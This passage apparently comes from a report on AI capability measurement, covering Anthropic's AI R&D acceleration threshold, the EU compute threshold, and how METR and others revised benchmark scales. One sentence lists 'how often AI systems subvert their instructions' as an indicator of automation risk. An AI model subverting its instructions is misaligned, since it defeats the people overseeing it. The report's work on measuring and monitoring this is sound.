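| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast; Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold in July |
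| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic has probably crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | That model hasn't met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment to the prospectus | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models |

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report, argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The investigation's two main findings are that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is the main reason it is still this fast. She concludes that together they meet the policy's conditions. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

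The case against is that nobody has clearly observed a doubling. METR's central benchmark estimate is below 2, and the baseline for that estimate may be too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against this.

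Anthropic's system card is about one model and its prospectus is about the company's direction, so they don't contradict each other. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations, so its own determination is enough to meet the rule. Whether it had already observed a doubling is a separate question that can't be settled from 1.9. Outsiders can't assess the expectation either, because Anthropic hasn't named the future models, said how much acceleration it expects from them or published its forecasts. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

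The August report shows how a threshold can distort how people describe a number. Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Few people would have cared about the difference between 1.97 and 2 if there had been no threshold at 2.

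The evidence was also getting weaker just as the answer became important. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete task-based tests were becoming saturated. Staff surveys can't easily replace these tests. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for basing conclusions about risk on a survey with sample size and framing problems.

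### 10²⁵ operations

Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by choosing something easier to measure than capability. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

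A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below it.

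A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and two people who do it will get nearly the same answer, so the measure is reliable. But its validity as a measure of capability is limited. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ today. The measure also leaves out improvements made after training, such as better tools or more computing time for each answer.

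The Act has two ways to deal with this mismatch. In individual cases, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose the relevant risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act. A delegated act takes effect unless there is an objection from the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

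A company can change its own threshold much more quickly than the EU can change one, which is useful when the technology moves fast. But the company can also relax a rule just when the rule would start to constrain it. The EU's slower procedure gives people outside the developer a say in the change.

### How much warning do developers need?

The best argument for more levels is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer needs six months to prepare for Critical, and the relevant score rises by 15 points a year. A warning level would need to be at least 7.5 points below Critical. If progress then doubled in speed, the score would rise those 7.5 points in only three months, and the developer would be unprepared despite having followed its rule.

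A warning tied to a forecast avoids this problem. The developer could start preparing as soon as it expects to reach Critical within six months, however many points away that is. Zinner points out that benchmark trends are a late signal of acceleration because the research behind the scores has already happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than test results.

Anthropic's twofold threshold is an early warning, since a doubling would come well before AI replaced all of the company's researchers. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. An early warning should come while the risks are still low, because it is useless if it arrives at the same time as the danger.

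But every extra level requires another decision about whether a model has reached it. METR needed 11 weeks of unusual access and about 100 pages to assess one threshold, and its team still disagreed about the result. With ten thresholds, a developer could spend much of its safety staff's time classifying models instead of making them safer. More thresholds would also create more borderline cases.

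In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose indicators that could provide other warnings, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. No single indicator tracks automation perfectly, but several together can reveal a problem that each would miss. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Chan and colleagues would let companies share sensitive figures only with auditors or key officials, which could also help with evidence that Anthropic won't publish.

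Continuous indicators can show change every month without requiring a verdict each time, but nobody has to respond to them. The extra level between High and Critical could therefore be worth having if it came with a modest but definite duty, such as testing more often, telling a regulator or starting to build the next safeguards. OpenAI's old medium level had no such duty, but OpenAI's statement in August that it couldn't rule out Critical led to action. For 25 days, "cannot rule out Critical" was in effect a third level between the two official ones. OpenAI could add that level to the framework and list the controls it requires.

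## How can a scale be revised so that old and new scores stay comparable?

Every revision of a scale raises the problem of what to do with past results. If OpenAI added a level between High and Critical, for example, people would want to know which of its earlier models belonged there. School testers have dealt with this problem for decades because they must keep replacing questions that pupils may already have seen. Truong and Koyejo argue that the testers' methods apply directly to AI benchmarks.

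### Harder tasks, corrected tasks and new definitions

A revision can add harder tasks at the top of a scale, correct faulty tasks or redefine what the scale measures. Old and new scores can stay comparable when a revision adds or corrects tasks, but not when it changes what the scale measures.

If tasks are made harder or corrected, the scale still measures the same ability, so a formula can convert old scores to new ones, just as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But if a scale of coding ability becomes a scale of research ability, no formula can convert the scores, because two models that both scored 140 for coding might score 130 and 150 for research.

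In June 1940, the testers behind the SAT, an American college admissions test, put its mathematics scores on the scale of its verbal test, according to *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002). Dorans points out that such a link between two different abilities depends on who takes the tests, since men's results give a different conversion from women's. A link between AI models' coding and mathematics scores would likewise depend on how many of the models were Claude models, which tend to be better at coding.

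A definition can also change gradually. The OECD has continued PISA's mathematics series under a new framework, but it warns that differences between 2018 and 2022 scores may partly reflect the test's changed emphasis.

A revision can also add only so much range at once. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, warn that no method of equating, the strictest form of score conversion, works well between tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. If the old version's longest task takes people a day and the new version's shortest takes a month, hardly any model will get informative results on both. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, describe scales that span many school grades, which testers often build by giving neighbouring grades some of the same questions. An AI evaluator could similarly add week-long tasks before month-long ones.

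When evaluators correct a benchmark, they have to update past results too. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 50 problems have wrong official answers, and an old model solves 60% of the other 45. It scores 27 out of 50, or 54%. If the evaluator then corrects the five answers, a new model of the same ability should score 60%, which would look like a six-point improvement. Regrading the old model's saved answers solves this. Dropping a faulty problem only requires recalculating the old scores, but rewording one requires running the old models again.

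### From 1.6 to 162

To connect two versions of a scale, testers need an anchor, which is something the versions share, usually a set of tasks. Cook and Eignor recommend that these tasks make up a set at least 20% as long as the test and resemble the whole test in content and difficulty. For METR's January 2026 suite of 228 tasks, that would be about 46 tasks, including some of the longest.

The test-takers can also be the anchor. If the same models take both versions of the test, evaluators can use the two sets of scores to work out how to convert between them. Schools rarely do this because few pupils would sit two long exams for this purpose, but an evaluator can run a model as often as the budget allows.

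Mean–sigma linking is a simple way to calculate the conversion:

old = A × new + B

A = (anchors' standard deviation on the old scale) / (their standard deviation on the new scale)

B = (anchors' mean on the old scale) − A × (their mean on the new scale)

A corrects the unit and B corrects the zero point. If the statistical model fits, nothing else needs correcting, because test results determine everything about the scale except its unit and zero point, as with the ECI.

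Suppose three benchmarks appear in both versions of an index. The last column shows what happens if the answers to the third benchmark leak before the evaluator fits the new version, making that benchmark look easier than it is.

| | Old scale | New scale | New scale after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark 2 | 140 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benchmark 3 | 150 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
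| Mean | 140 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation | 8.16 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| A | – | 20 | 24.7 |
| B | – | 130 | 129.3 |
| Old-scale score of a model at 1.6 | – | 162 | 169 |

The leak brings the anchors closer together on the new scale, and the formula stretches all the scores to compensate, as if the unit had changed. A model at 0.5, in the middle of the anchors, comes out at 142 instead of 140. The model at 1.6 is far above the hardest anchor, as leading models usually are, so its error is seven points, or nearly half a year of progress at 15 points a year.

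Testers call a change in an anchor's difficulty "drift", and they look for it by checking how far each converted anchor is from its old value. Here the converted anchors are at 129.3, 141.7 and 149.1, so the second benchmark wrongly appears to have drifted most. Leaving out one benchmark at a time gives the model a score of 162, 170 or 177, and the numbers alone don't show which is right. With a dozen anchors, the leaked one would stand out because the other eleven would roughly agree.

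More anchors also reduce ordinary errors. *On mean-sigma estimators and bias* shows that the mean-sigma method has a built-in bias, which depends partly on the number of anchors and how precisely testers know each anchor's difficulty. In the paper's small simulation, this bias was modest compared with random error.

### Fitting two tests at once

A joint fit uses all the results from both versions instead of just the anchors' means and standard deviations. PIRLS, an international reading test for children of about ten, works this way. Its testers set the average of the participating countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100 in 2001, and they have linked each later round to the one before. Foy and Yin, in *Scaling the PIRLS 2016 Achievement Data*, explain how they linked 2016 to 2011:

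1. They combined the answers of about 230,000 pupils from each year. Of the 229 questions, 54 were only in the 2011 test, 94 were only in the 2016 test and 81 were in both.
2. A computer estimated the difficulty of every question and the ability of both groups of pupils on one new scale. The distance between the groups was the change in reading ability.
3. The 2011 pupils now had two sets of scores, one from the original fit and one from the joint fit. The testers found the linear conversion that lined up the second set with the first.
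4. They applied the same conversion to the 2016 pupils.

Suppose an AI index has published an average of 140 for last year's models. A joint fit of both years' models gives last year's an average of 141, with the same spread as before, and this year's an average of 149. Subtracting one point from every score restores last year's published average and gives this year's models an average of 148.

The joint fit still assumes that the shared questions were equally hard in both years. The PIRLS testers couldn't assume this in 2021, when about half of the countries switched from paper to computers. Some questions might have been easier on a screen and others harder.

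Bezirhan, Foy and von Davier, in *PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology*, describe how scores were kept comparable when countries switched from paper to computer reading tests. These countries also gave paper tests to a random group of pupils, who should have read as well, on average, as the pupils who used computers. The testers therefore put the paper results on the published scale first, then converted the computer results so that their mean and standard deviation matched those of the paper group.

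AI evaluators have a similar problem when they change their test software, for example by giving agents better tools or more time. They can solve it more directly by running the same models on both versions. If the new software raises scores in a regular way, they can convert old scores to new ones. But if it helps some models far more than others, the test has started to measure something else, such as skill with the new tools.

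### The SAT gets a new average

The early SAT did not link scores from one sitting to the next. From 1926 the testers reset the average to 500 for each sitting, so nobody could compare scores from different years. This became unfair in 1938, when they began to hold the test twice a year and the April and June groups differed in ability. A student who took the test with the stronger group would get a lower score for the same performance.

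In the early 1940s the SAT's makers stopped resetting the average and began linking every edition to the earlier ones. From then on, a score of 500 represented the average of about 10,000 students who had taken the test in 1941, many of them applicants to prestigious colleges in the eastern United States. As more people applied to college, the averages fell, and by 1990 they were about 422 in verbal and 475 in mathematics. A student who scored 450 in verbal and 470 in mathematics that year would have seemed better at mathematics, but was above average only in verbal.

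The top of the scale had problems too. On some verbal editions, a perfect paper converted to only about 770. The testers awarded 800 anyway, so omitting one of the 85 questions could lower a student's score by 30 to 40 points. Sometimes they filled the gap by adding up to 30 points to scores near the top, which made the best students' results less comparable between editions.

In 1995 the College Board, which runs the SAT, introduced a new scale. It was set so that the roughly one million test-takers who finished school in 1990 would have averaged 500 on both the verbal and math tests. Converting old scores to the new scale kept students in the same order but changed the gaps between them.

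| Share of the 1990 group at or above the score | Verbal, old → new | Mathematics, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 570 → 640 | 650 → 640 |
| 25% | 500 → 570 | 560 → 570 |
| 50% | 420 → 500 | 470 → 500 |
| 75% | 340 → 420 | 380 → 430 |
| 90% | 280 → 360 | 310 → 360 |

In mathematics, the gap between old scores of 380 and 650 shrank from 270 points to 210, and the average gap between men and women shrank from 43 points to 38, although nobody's answers had changed. Anyone who measures a trend across a revision like this has to convert the old scores to the new scale first.

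Users have to convert their thresholds as well. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a combined SAT score of 1150 had been high enough for admission to UCLA, but that applicants would need 1230 on the new scale. If an AI index raised all its scores by eight points and a safety rule kept its threshold of 150, the rule would start to cover models that used to score 142, even though no one had decided to make it stricter.

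A 1961 report for the College Board recommended keeping the 1941 scale because, in Dorans's summary, any new reference group would eventually become outdated too and every change confuses the people who use the scores. Dorans recommends repairing a scale when the average has moved too far from the middle, when scores crowd towards one end, or when the reference group is no longer relevant. For AI, crowding will usually be the first of these problems to appear, because leading models keep reaching the top of the tests.

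### Which numbers should readers see?

After linking two versions, a maintainer can leave the published scores alone and convert only the new ones, as PIRLS does. Alternatively, the maintainer can recompute the whole series with the new method. This applies the corrections to every model, but it also changes published scores, so a paper that cites a score of 147 may no longer match the website. Recomputing therefore works best with version numbers and an archive of the old values.

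Publishing scores on both versions for a period, such as six months, gives users time to adjust and lets the evaluator test the conversion. If the evaluator builds the conversion from existing models and then runs each new release on both versions, the new models' converted scores should match their actual ones. A growing mismatch would be a sign of leaks or of a real difference between the tests. Running both versions doubles the amount of testing, which may be too much for a suite of long tasks.

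### Errors that add up

Even a careful conversion adds some uncertainty, because different anchors would have given a slightly different conversion and therefore a slightly different trend. This uncertainty is called linking error, and the OECD includes it when testing whether a change in PISA scores is statistically significant. Robitzsch and Lüdtke study it in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*. For PIRLS, Foy and Yin measure it by the difference between the 2011 pupils' results in the original fit and the joint fit.

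Converting scores between versions of a scale adds error that comparisons within one version don't have. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, their difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, and a gap of about 4.2 points is significant. If the models took different versions and the conversion adds a standard error of 2 points, the total is √(2.1² + 2²) = 2.9, and the gap has to be about 5.7 points. Running the two models more often won't reduce the conversion error.

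Linking errors accumulate if each new version is linked only to the one before. Independent errors of 2 points per link add up to 2 × √n points after n links, which is 4 points after four links and 6 after nine. Errors in the same direction add up faster. If leaks make scores 2 points too high at every link, the scale will be 8 points too high after four links.

Linking a recent version of a test directly to an early one can reveal whether the scale has drifted. The SAT's testers gave students a 2005 edition again alongside one from 2010, and calculated a new conversion from raw to scaled scores for the 2005 edition. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compared the new conversion with the original and found that the reading and mathematics scales had drifted upwards moderately at most.

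### Old models can't have seen new tasks

School testers have far more test-takers than AI evaluators do. Cook and Eignor say the SAT's testers typically used 2,500 to 3,000 students per question when they linked editions with one common statistical model. Ho and colleagues used 179 AI models, many of them closely related, for the method behind the ECI. Test suites with only a few dozen long tasks also give evaluators little choice of anchors.

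A company can also shut down an old model or change it without notice, and the model's saved answers don't show how it would do on new tasks. Keeping tasks secret is also harder for AI evaluators than for PIRLS, which publishes some of its passages after each round and keeps the others secret for the next. An evaluator who tests a closed model normally has to send the secret tasks to the developer's computers, and any task that later gets into training data can stop working as an anchor.

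But AI evaluators can store an open-weight model and run it again in ten years. As long as each attempt starts afresh, earlier tests won't affect its performance. It also can't have trained on a task written after its training ended. Stored models are therefore good anchors for adding new tasks.

Old models fail almost all of the hardest new tasks, so their results barely show how hard those tasks are. New models can solve some of them but may have already seen the old tasks. The best links between old and new scores therefore come from new tasks of medium difficulty, which the stronger stored models can sometimes solve. An evaluator could store a dozen or more models from different developers, add new ones every year, and save every answer along with the version of the test software. Many leading models are closed, so the link would still be weakest at the top of the scale unless developers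 agreed to keep retired models available for testing.

The time horizon depends less on old models, since a new task can be added as soon as skilled people have been timed doing it. But the scale then depends on how fast those people work. If the next group METR recruits takes 20% less time than the last, the new tasks will look 20% shorter than they should. Asking the new group to repeat some old tasks would reveal the difference.

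### Revising levels that are defined in words

No formula can convert verbal ratings, but a careful reviser can still preserve much of the series.

Splitting a level is the safest change. If the OECD divided level 3 of its language scale into 3a and 3b, only systems at level 3 would need new ratings, and anyone comparing new ratings with old ones could count both 3a and 3b as level 3.

Adding a level above the top one takes more care, because the top level usually has no upper limit. Google DeepMind's level 5 covers every system that is better than all people. A new level 6 would put an upper limit on level 5, so any system already at level 5 would have to be rated again. Levels 0 to 4 would stay the same, as PISA's higher levels did when the OECD added new ones at the bottom.

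The old definitions should not change. Google DeepMind could rename level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" without affecting any ratings, because the 99th-percentile requirement didn't change. But specifying that "most" tasks means 90% of them would create a new definition, even though it might look like a clarification, because it could move a system with uneven performance across tasks from level 4 to level 1.

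If the wording has to change, the reviser should publish it as a new version and have raters apply it to past systems without seeing the old ratings. Suppose 40 systems were at level 3 under the old wording, and the new wording puts 30 of them at level 3 and 10 at level 2. Readers then know that about a quarter of old level 3 ratings would now be lower, although they can't tell where a particular system outside the sample belongs.

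Raters' standards can also drift while the scale's wording stays the same. A performance that seemed robust in 2024 may look shaky to someone used to the models of late 2026. Mixing some old cases in with the new ones, and removing names and dates from all of them, would show whether raters have become stricter.

A scale with both levels and scores allows another check on whether a level has kept its meaning. Tong and Kolen describe the Bookmark method, in which judges go through test questions from easiest to hardest and mark the last one that someone who barely qualifies for a level would have a set chance, such as two in three, of answering correctly. Their marks determine the level's cut point. After adding new tasks, an AI evaluator could ask judges to repeat this with the level's old wording. If the converted cut point stayed about the same, the level would still mean roughly the same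 thing. If it moved, the evaluator would have to choose between keeping the wording and keeping the cut point.

### When to declare a break

A maintainer should choose the rule for a break before seeing how the revision affects the latest models. A reasonable rule is to continue the series only if all of these are true:

- The scale still measures the same ability.
- One conversion works for all the main groups of models.
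- The linking error is small compared with the differences that people use the scale to detect.

The first condition matters even if the old and new scores match well. Coding and research ability might rise together in today's models but not in later ones, so a good match between coding and research scores now wouldn't justify treating them as one series.

To check the second condition, an evaluator could run ten or more models from several developers on both versions. If the converted scores are about right on average but four points too low for one developer's models and four too high for another's, a single conversion would mislead anyone comparing the two developers.

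Whether the third condition is met depends on how the scores will be used. A linking error of 2 points gives a margin of about 4 points either way. That is tolerable for measuring a year's progress of 15 points, but too large for deciding whether a new model is 3 points better than an old one. For that comparison, the evaluator should run both models on the new version instead of converting the old score.

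If the series fails any of these tests for its main use, the new scale should have a new name, and charts shouldn't join the two sets of scores with a line. The old results should stay online with the date of the last update. Scoring as many stored models as possible on the new scale would give it a history from the start.

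## What happened when AI capability scales were revised?

METR revised its time horizon three times in 2026. In January it enlarged the test suite and changed the software that runs the tests. In March it corrected a mistake in the curve it fits to the results, and in November it added much longer tasks. For the first two revisions, METR published old and new values for the same models, so readers can see unusually clearly how much a revision can change the scores.

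### Three estimates for Claude Opus 4.5

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 with a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes, the highest at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The January revision raised the 50% horizon to 320 minutes, and the March correction lowered it to 293.

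The total change was only four minutes because larger changes nearly cancelled out. METR also ran the model on the old tasks with the new software, so the effect of changing the software can be separated from the effect of changing the tasks.

| Step | Time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 289 minutes | – |
| New software, old tasks | 270 minutes | −19 |
| New software, new tasks | 320 minutes | +50 |
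| Corrected curve | 293 minutes | −27 |

Some of this is chance, since an agent that repeats a task doesn't always get the same result.

The January revision narrowed the confidence interval much more than it moved the estimate. The old interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and the new one from 170 to 729, so its width fell from 3.5 doublings to 2.1. This narrowing was the main benefit of having more long tasks, as METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

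However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite. The other lengths are estimates. The confidence interval doesn't include errors in task lengths, so it makes the new figure look somewhat more certain than it is.

### What changed in January

METR calls the January version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) and the original TH1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 to 228. It also edited 53 tasks, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or agents could easily cheat on them. For 26 of the 53, it changed the estimate of how long a person needs to complete the task. Such a change can move an agent's horizon even if the agent succeeds as often as before.

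The other 102 tasks stayed the same. They make up 45% of the new suite, well above the 20% that Cook and Eignor recommend for linking two school tests. But most of the new suite's long tasks can't be among those 102, because the old suite had only 14 long tasks. The two versions therefore overlap least on the long tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the leading models.

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It compared the two by running five models on the old tasks. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. But when it repeated the comparison with three models on the new suite, the differences nearly disappeared,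 and o3's horizon rose slightly, from 116 minutes to 119. The software seems to have mattered much less than the change of tasks.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 values. Some models were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR skipped others because they had been far behind the best models when they came out. It could re-estimate an early GPT-4 and o1-preview because it had run them on the new tasks with the old software just before OpenAI withdrew them.

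### The order held, but the gaps changed

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All seven models rank in the same order on both versions, but the distances between them changed a lot. On TH1, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's. On TH1.1, their horizons are nearly equal.

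The revision also changed which of two later steps was larger. On TH1, the step from o3 to GPT-5 multiplied the horizon by 1.5, and the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 multiplied it by 2.1. On TH1.1, the factors are 1.8 and 1.5. A claim made in December that Anthropic's step was larger than OpenAI's would have been wrong by the end of January, although neither company had changed its models.

The older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, so progress looked faster. METR gives these doubling times:

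| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new version, TH1.1, than on TH1. The 20% is the reduction in doubling time, while the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. The revision affects forecasts more, because the trend since 2024 multiplies the time horizon by about 10 each year on TH1 and by about 17 on TH1.1.

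The doubling time from 2019 is less reassuring than it looks, because METR had no TH1.1 values for the three earliest models and used their TH1 values in both calculations. GPT-4 is also near the middle of the period, so lowering its value affects the trend's curvature more than its slope. METR did find that a straight line fitted slightly less well than before.

Most of the change must come from the new estimates rather than from the different sets of models the two versions cover. A line through only the seven models above gives a doubling time of about 173 days on TH1 and 138 days on TH1.1, which is also a 20% cut.

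A school tester might have used mean–sigma linking to remove the change. Measured in doublings, the seven models are 1.27 times as spread out on TH1.1 as on TH1. Linking would shrink the new scale by that factor to match the old one, and the new doubling time would rise from 131 days to 166, almost exactly what it was before. METR had a good reason not to do this, because its unit is human time. If people need eight hours for a task, shrinking the scale to fit old results would make the hours wrong. However, the measured speed of progress then depends on task lengths, which METR has mostly estimated for the longest tasks.

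METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval. But it adds that the interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the old and new sets overlap heavily. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different trend.

The revised scale still showed progress speeding up. The horizon doubled 1.8 times as fast after the start of 2024 as over the whole period on TH1, and 2.2 times as fast on TH1.1. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on other maths and programming measures, so METR's new tasks can't be the only cause.

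### A penalty that made strong models look stronger

The March correction removed a penalty on steep curves from METR's calculation. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop estimates from becoming extreme, a technique called regularization. But METR concluded it had no good reason to push these slopes towards zero.

The penalty had different effects on weak and strong agents. A strong agent passes most of the short tasks and fails few long ones, so its results mainly determine the upper part of the curve. If the curve falls too gently, it reaches 50% at too long a task length. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is 9.9 hours. With a slope of 0.7, it is 7.9 hours, which is 20% shorter.

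Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, which is about the largest reduction METR found for recent models. Older models changed less, and 80% horizons generally went up.

The correction barely affects the trend, but a 20% cut can easily change which of two rival models is ahead. A cut of that size removes about a third of a doubling from a model's horizon. On TH1.1, horizons doubled nearly eight times between the start of 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5, so removing a third of a doubling from the end would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 92.

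More corrections may follow. Most of the other reasonable methods METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and raised their 80% horizons. Using different curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and at most doubled the 80% horizon.

Errors in task lengths probably make the strongest models look better than they are, because the tasks that METR lists as longest are more likely to be ones whose length it has overestimated. METR found that an estimate is within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time, and a single person's measured time within a factor of three.

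To estimate how much errors in the task lengths affect the horizon, METR added random noise to the lengths, recalculated the horizon 200 times at each level of noise and extended the trend back to where the lengths would have no error. If doubling the variance of the errors raises the horizon by 43%, for example, removing the errors should lower it by 30%. METR estimated that removing them would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A simpler test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

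None of these methods moves most models' estimates outside their published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

### Longer tasks and less certain answers

These corrections didn't give METR harder tasks for the next models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked for tasks that would take people between 16 hours and five days. It also argued that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools through which people use the models, and criticized METR for not testing with them. METR now lists both tools among the setups it can choose. If it tests new models with a better setup than it used for old ones, the trend will reflect improvements in both the setup and the models.

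Over ten working days in September, METR (2026) used five tasks to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. One was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Five demanding tasks can provide useful evidence on that question, but they can't place a model precisely on a scale built from 228 tasks.

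On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a new version of the time horizon, TH2, and a new index called MCI. They tested public models and focused on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, they found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The tasks that call for judgment included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people at the scoring. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the failures.

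Adding longer coding tasks extends the old scale, but adding judgment tasks changes what it measures. If half of a new suite tested judgment, the time horizon could fall sharply even though the models were as good at coding as before. Human time is also an awkward measure of judgment, because one researcher may choose a good question in ten minutes while another spends a month on a bad one. A separate index for judgment is therefore sensible, as long as nobody treats it as a continuation of the time horizon.

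Judging by January's results, readers should be cautious about joining TH1.1 and TH2 values. The horizon estimates for the seven models in the table moved by about half a doubling on average, or two months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A jump of that size between the last model measured on TH1.1 and the first measured on TH2 would be weak evidence of a breakthrough.

METR kept both earlier versions on its website, along with the data and a dated list of changes. Even so, after the move to TH1.1, the page's FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, its TH1 value, rather than the TH1.1 value of 3 hours 34 minutes. Newsroom America made a similar mistake when it wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months.

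### Four other ways to revise a scale

Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI when it gets new results. It also runs FrontierMath and has had to correct individual problems in it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, replaces its Intelligence Index with new versions. ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, starts a new numbered test.

| Revision | What changed | Did old models take the test again? | What happened to old values? | Example of the effect |
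|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, January 2026 | Tasks and test software | 14 of 33 | METR kept them online | GPT-5: 138 → 214 minutes |
| Time horizon, March 2026 | Curve fitting | No need | METR replaced them and published a comparison | Opus 4.5: 320 → 293 minutes |
| ECI, repeatedly | Data and fitted values | No need | Epoch AI replaces them | o1: 142.3 → 142.7 |
| Artificial Analysis v4.3, September 2026 | Version of the index | Leading models have scores on both | The new version has its own scale | GPT-6 Astra: 61 → 53 |
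| FrontierMath Tier 4, June 2026 | 12 problems corrected, 7 dropped | Only reworded problems require it | Epoch AI kept a page for the old version | GPT-5.4 Pro: 38% on the old set, perhaps 62% without faulty problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | A new kind of test | It has no earlier version to repeat | The older tests keep their own scores | Opus 5: 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 |

### Small shifts in the ECI

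The known shifts in old ECI scores are small. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. At 15 points a year, that 0.4-point difference equals about ten days of progress.

Scores at the top could shift more, because every refit keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original fit, the two models were 0.84 raw units apart. Suppose new benchmark results bring GPT-5 0.04 units closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and change nothing else. GPT-5 would still get 150, so every other model's score would move about 5% further from 130. A model at 167, GPT-6 Astra's score in September, would rise to about 169, while GPT-4 would fall by only a quarter of a point.

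This is still small compared with two years of progress. In the later edition, o1, released in December 2024, was about 24 points behind Astra, so a reader can compare them with some confidence. The trend is also usable, because Epoch AI applies the same fit to every model. Its estimate of recent progress has stayed about the same, at 15 points a year with data to December 2025 and 14 with data to September 2026, although they cover different periods.

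Recalculating old values doesn't remove the tilt towards maths and coding that Lewis sees in the newer benchmarks. Epoch AI also says it may choose different models to set the scale, which would be harmless as long as it converted every score the same way.

### How GPT-6 Astra lost eight points

Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) lists the same model at 53, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the highest score. Later in September, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58.

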